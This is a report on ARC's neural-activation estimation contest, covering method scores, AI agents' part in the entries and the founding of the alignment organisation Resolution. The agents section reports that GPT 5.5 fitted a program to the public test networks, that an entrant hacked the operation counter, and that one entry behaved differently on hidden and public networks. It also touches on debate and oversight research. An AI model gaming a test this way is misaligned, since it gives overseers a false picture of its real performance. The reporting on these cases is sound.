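skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, used a fixed set of directions that covers the sphere very evenly. The set has 129 groups of 256 perpendicular axes, and using both ends of each axis gives 129 × 256 × 2 = 66,048 inputs. Any two axes from different groups meet at the same angle, about 86 degrees.

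Four teams built this set, according to *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026). One of those teams also proved that, in an idealised, infinitely wide network, no other fixed set of at most that many directions, with positive weights, could be more than about 0.02% better.

*Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* describes two entries, one mechanistic and one based on these directions. The mechanistic entry changed how ARC's algorithm summarises fourth-order cumulants. It was much more accurate than the original third-order version in the team's own tests, but did worse than ordinary random sampling on the leaderboard. The other entry scored 18 times better.

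That better entry was partly analytic. Suppose a neuron in layer 9 has an average of 0.52 over the chosen directions, while an analytic calculation gives 0.50. The 0.02 excess is probably an error in the sample, and it will affect later layers. The program estimated how much such errors changed the final output and subtracted most of that estimate. This reduced the final error by an average of 17.6% across 50 networks and helped on 34 of them.

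| Phase 1 method | Public score (billionths, lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Modified cumulant propagation | 1,653 |
| Ordinary random sampling | 647 |
| Fixed directions | 155 |
| Fixed directions with an analytic correction | 91 |
| First place on the final public board (method unpublished) | 18 |

The write-up *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes a similar experience. Its author built a sampler that scored 23 times better than their analytic estimator, which was no more accurate than an example supplied with the contest.

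One entrant, jamesrahenry, tested how much better formulas could have helped by replacing quantities inside an analytic estimator with their true values, which nobody could have computed within the budget. With the true averages and covariances at every layer, the estimator scored 55 billionths, still three times worse than first place. With each neuron's true third- and fourth-order statistics as well, it scored about 8 billionths. He thinks the experiment shows that this class of methods loses in Phase 1. But only two scores were better than the second result, and the organisers later removed both from the board, so it would beat every score that remains. A mechanistic method could therefore win in principle at this depth, but it would need very accurate information beyond averages and covariances.

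It is also unclear how the top entry works. Before the discount for using little compute, its error was about five times lower than that of the entries using fixed directions, which no fixed set of that size should allow. It may adapt to each network. Each of the 129 groups of axes gives its own estimate, and most entrants averaged them. One entrant reduced the error by about the same factor of five by choosing the weights using the true answers, but by only about 1% when he used information available to contestants.

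### Phase 2 suited the theory better

For Phase 2, ARC made the networks wider and shallower to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. A measurement by jamesrahenry suggests why this would work. With the same fairly small number of operations, a basic analytic method and plain sampling were about equally accurate in networks of the Phase 1 shape. At a width of 1,024, the analytic method stayed more accurate than sampling up to at least 48 layers.

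*Everything we tried*, by the one-person team 504aldo, provides the most detailed evidence. It includes the code and reasoning behind an entry that ranked tenth of 139 on 10 September. The entry uses no sampling and starts from ARC's third-order algorithm, which would have needed 3.7 times the permitted operations for networks of this size.

Most of that cost comes from keeping track of departures from a bell curve. Each ReLU layer creates some, and later layers transform them, so by the end the program is carrying 15 sets. 504aldo made three main changes:

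1. He rearranged the calculation so that each set needs four large matrix multiplications per layer instead of about seven, with no loss of accuracy.
2. He estimated most of the fourth-order information from the covariances, using a single number per layer. This halved the error at almost no cost.
3. He kept only the most important directions for the older sets. ARC had been exploring a related idea for covariances, as AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026) notes.

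The final version used a faster way of multiplying matrices and needed about a quarter of the budget. It scored 5.4 billionths, compared with 393 for ARC's simpler example and roughly 1,200 for plain sampling. *Complementary errors beat either branch* describes a blend of three parts covariance propagation to one part sampling, which scored 304.

The leaders' scores were about twice as good as 504aldo's, and he does not know how they did it. Their programs were more accurate than his but used about as much compute as his would if it ignored all the older sets. He suspects that they use an entirely different representation. The leading score that day was more than 400 times better than plain sampling's, and no surviving Phase 1 entry had beaten sampling by nearly as much. The leaders were therefore probably using the weights analytically, but until they publish their methods, nobody else can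 say whether ARC would call those methods mechanistic.

### A theory judged by a leaderboard

The matching sampling principle is supposed to hold for networks of the Phase 1 shape too. Neither of the sampling-free entries described in jamesrahenry's update matched ordinary sampling on those networks. This counts against ARC's hope that outsiders would quickly find a good estimator, but it doesn't refute the principle, which says only that such an estimator exists and allows it to be slower by a constant factor. At the July town hall, ARC still expected cumulant propagation to beat carefully arranged sampling in the long run.

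The change in the networks' shape before Phase 2 makes that round a weak test of which approach is better in general. The change was sensible for a contest meant to produce research, and ARC had earlier made the networks deeper, which hurt its own methods. But a success at width 1,024 does not overturn the result at width 256. Claims for the theory therefore have to specify the width, depth and budget at which it wins.

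A score also does not show whether an entry is "mechanistic", the property ARC cares about. Averaging over the 66,048 directions assumes that untested directions resemble tested ones, which ARC's working definition of the term forbids, even though the directions are not chosen at random. 504aldo's program is much closer to being mechanistic, but it contains 16 numbers fitted on eight networks, and he does not know why the fourth-order shortcut works.

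ARC therefore reserved part of the prize money to award at its own discretion. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) give more weight to mechanistic ideas than to heavy sampling, finely tuned constants or AI-written code that nobody can decipher. The two kinds of prize create conflicting incentives, because a team competing on score has a reason to keep its method secret. Twenty Phase 1 participants published their findings, but some of the highest-ranked did not.

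All of this work was on untrained networks. A contest on trained networks would be closer to ARC's goal but harder to design. Entrants could use a lot of compute beforehand to fit a predictor to networks of the chosen type, and might win that way without explaining anything.

### What the AI agents did

ARC encouraged entrants to use language models and considered their use part of the experiment, and most entrants did use them. According to jamesrahenry, nearly every write-up from the last days of Phase 1 describes AI agents running most of the experiments under a person's direction. One entrant produced an 82-page report without opening a code editor. In Phase 2, Claude wrote every line of 504aldo's program, while he chose the directions to explore, ran the experiments and decided what to keep.

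This made it easy to try ideas and discard them. 504aldo lists 25 dead ends, each with a measurement and a suggested cause. Another team tested his fourth-order shortcut in its own program and found that the relationship grew weaker with depth instead of stronger. The two had measured different quantities, but the exchange led him to correct a labelling mistake in his post. A third entrant cut the program's computation by about 3.5% by changing one constant.

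The agents also wasted effort. One Phase 1 team ran about 90 experiments on a learned component that used 61% of the program's computing, then deleted it and found that it had contributed nothing. Another entrant found that GPT 5.5 had fitted a program to the public test networks, and a second language model caught the problem in an audit.

People exploited the scoring as well. ARC had warned that its operation counter was easy to hack. One participant found an operation whose additions the counter missed, used it to reach roughly tenth place on the public leaderboard, then reported it and declared the score invalid. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner noticed an entry that used exactly the same number of operations on every hidden network but a varying number on the public ones. AIcrowd's safeguard was the final re-run on networks that no entrant had seen.

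The number of entrants may overstate how many independent attempts ARC received. After 504aldo released his code, a commenter counted 13 exact copies submitted from other accounts. Several Phase 1 teams also arrived separately at the same 66,048 directions. According to jamesrahenry, this shows that the structure was there to be found. The 82-page report's author suspected that the entries converged partly because everyone was consulting similar models. Both explanations could be true, but if similar models contributed to the convergence, adding more agents may not add many new ideas.

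AI agents have also done well on other scored problems in alignment. Anthropic had them try to reduce particular failures in a model, such as deception, without harming its abilities. The best method they found for deception beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. Like the entrants in ARC's contest, these agents could measure their progress against benchmarks, which much conceptual work on alignment lacks.

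### Resolution

Resolution is a much larger attempt to add both people and agents. Its founders launched it in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Three came from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute and four from Timaeus. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads Resolution, and Murfet left the top research post at Timaeus to join him. Irving's team at the institute had run the Alignment Project, a £30 million programme that funds outside research.

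Resolution's founders hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million at first. Resolution has since received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, which confirmed it six weeks after their first conversation. Of this, $108 million is guaranteed, including a small amount to pass on to other groups. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. The grant is about a thousand times the prize money in ARC's contest.

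Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. A few research directors will each choose their own team's direction, culture and hires, and report to Irving. The founders want to keep the focus and independence of small groups while sharing engineers, computing and security. They expect that using the most advanced models will come to require good security, which a small non-profit might not be able to afford.

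They also hope that researchers in different areas will solve one another's problems. SLT might show when in training to intervene and which properties of a model can be changed, but it cannot determine how the model should behave. Irving's field, scalable oversight, is the study of how to supervise models that are more capable than their supervisors. In debate, for example, two models argue opposite sides and a person judges between them. Such a method might determine which behaviour to train for. In return, theories of learning might predict whether ordinary training will ever reach the honest strategies that make debate safe. Similarly, ARC has produced conjectures that complexity theorists might settle without joining ARC.

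### Theory as a filter for automated research

Resolution's founders think theory makes AI-run research more trustworthy. Agents can now run experiments and prove theorems in large numbers, and the founders gave the disproof of Erdős's conjecture about points exactly one unit apart as an example. But real progress is hard to tell from apparent progress, because an experiment may succeed for a reason that disappears in the next model, and a correct proof may rest on assumptions that real networks don't satisfy.

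A team that alternates between theory and experiment can use each to check the other. It builds a theory to explain some results, derives a new prediction and tests it. Because a false lead must get past both checks, one person can supervise more AI agents. The founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", though they acknowledge that their theories will be simplified and that even a formal proof will need experimental support.

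ARC's contest is some evidence for this. Agents could pursue dozens of ideas because scoring quickly ruled out most of the bad ones, and the best-documented Phase 2 entry grew out of a theoretical paper. But ARC needed years of work to state a problem that a computer could score. Resolution's plan requires agents to help with that earlier stage too, where its founders say current models lack the judgement of the best researchers. They intend to collect examples of expert judgement and train models on them. Much of the early work will be more mundane, such as having one company's model check the work of another's.

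The founders are not confident that any of this will work in time. They cite *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues, for a detailed discussion of what could go wrong. Even a model that isn't deceptive makes mistakes, and when a project depends on taste, some are very hard to catch. This is a serious problem for a programme that relies on agents to produce more work than its staff can read.

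### Who gets to join

Money is no longer the main obstacle to growth, at least for Resolution, whose founders say the field is short of people experienced enough to start and lead new groups. They say their own recruitment may worsen the shortage elsewhere. At launch, they did not plan to hire or train researchers who still needed substantial mentorship, and they acknowledged this could reduce opportunities for beginners. They hope other organisations will create posts for younger people with their own ideas. Until then, Turner's mentoring and open contests like ARC's are easier ways in, although neither guarantees a job.

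One of the first groups to join, with reservations, was a team working on agent foundations, the attempt to find a basic theory of minds and agents, including how they form concepts, trust one another and reason about a world they are part of. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen lists the members as himself, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. They continue a tradition that began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley. One of their projects builds on condensation, Eisenstat's theory of concepts, which makes it close to the work on natural latents. Gillen had helped find the error in Wentworth and Lorell's proof in that work. The team plans to recruit more experienced researchers first, and interns and junior staff later.

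Gillen thinks the team's research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he generally gives higher priority to efforts to delay or stop its development. Before joining, he worried that Resolution's work on automation might make AI systems more capable and leave less time before superintelligence. His best guess is that Resolution will stick to making good use of existing models. He does not want anyone to take the team's joining as an endorsement of everything else Resolution does. The team joined partly to see whether AI can speed up its research, and Gillen is not sure how much it will help.
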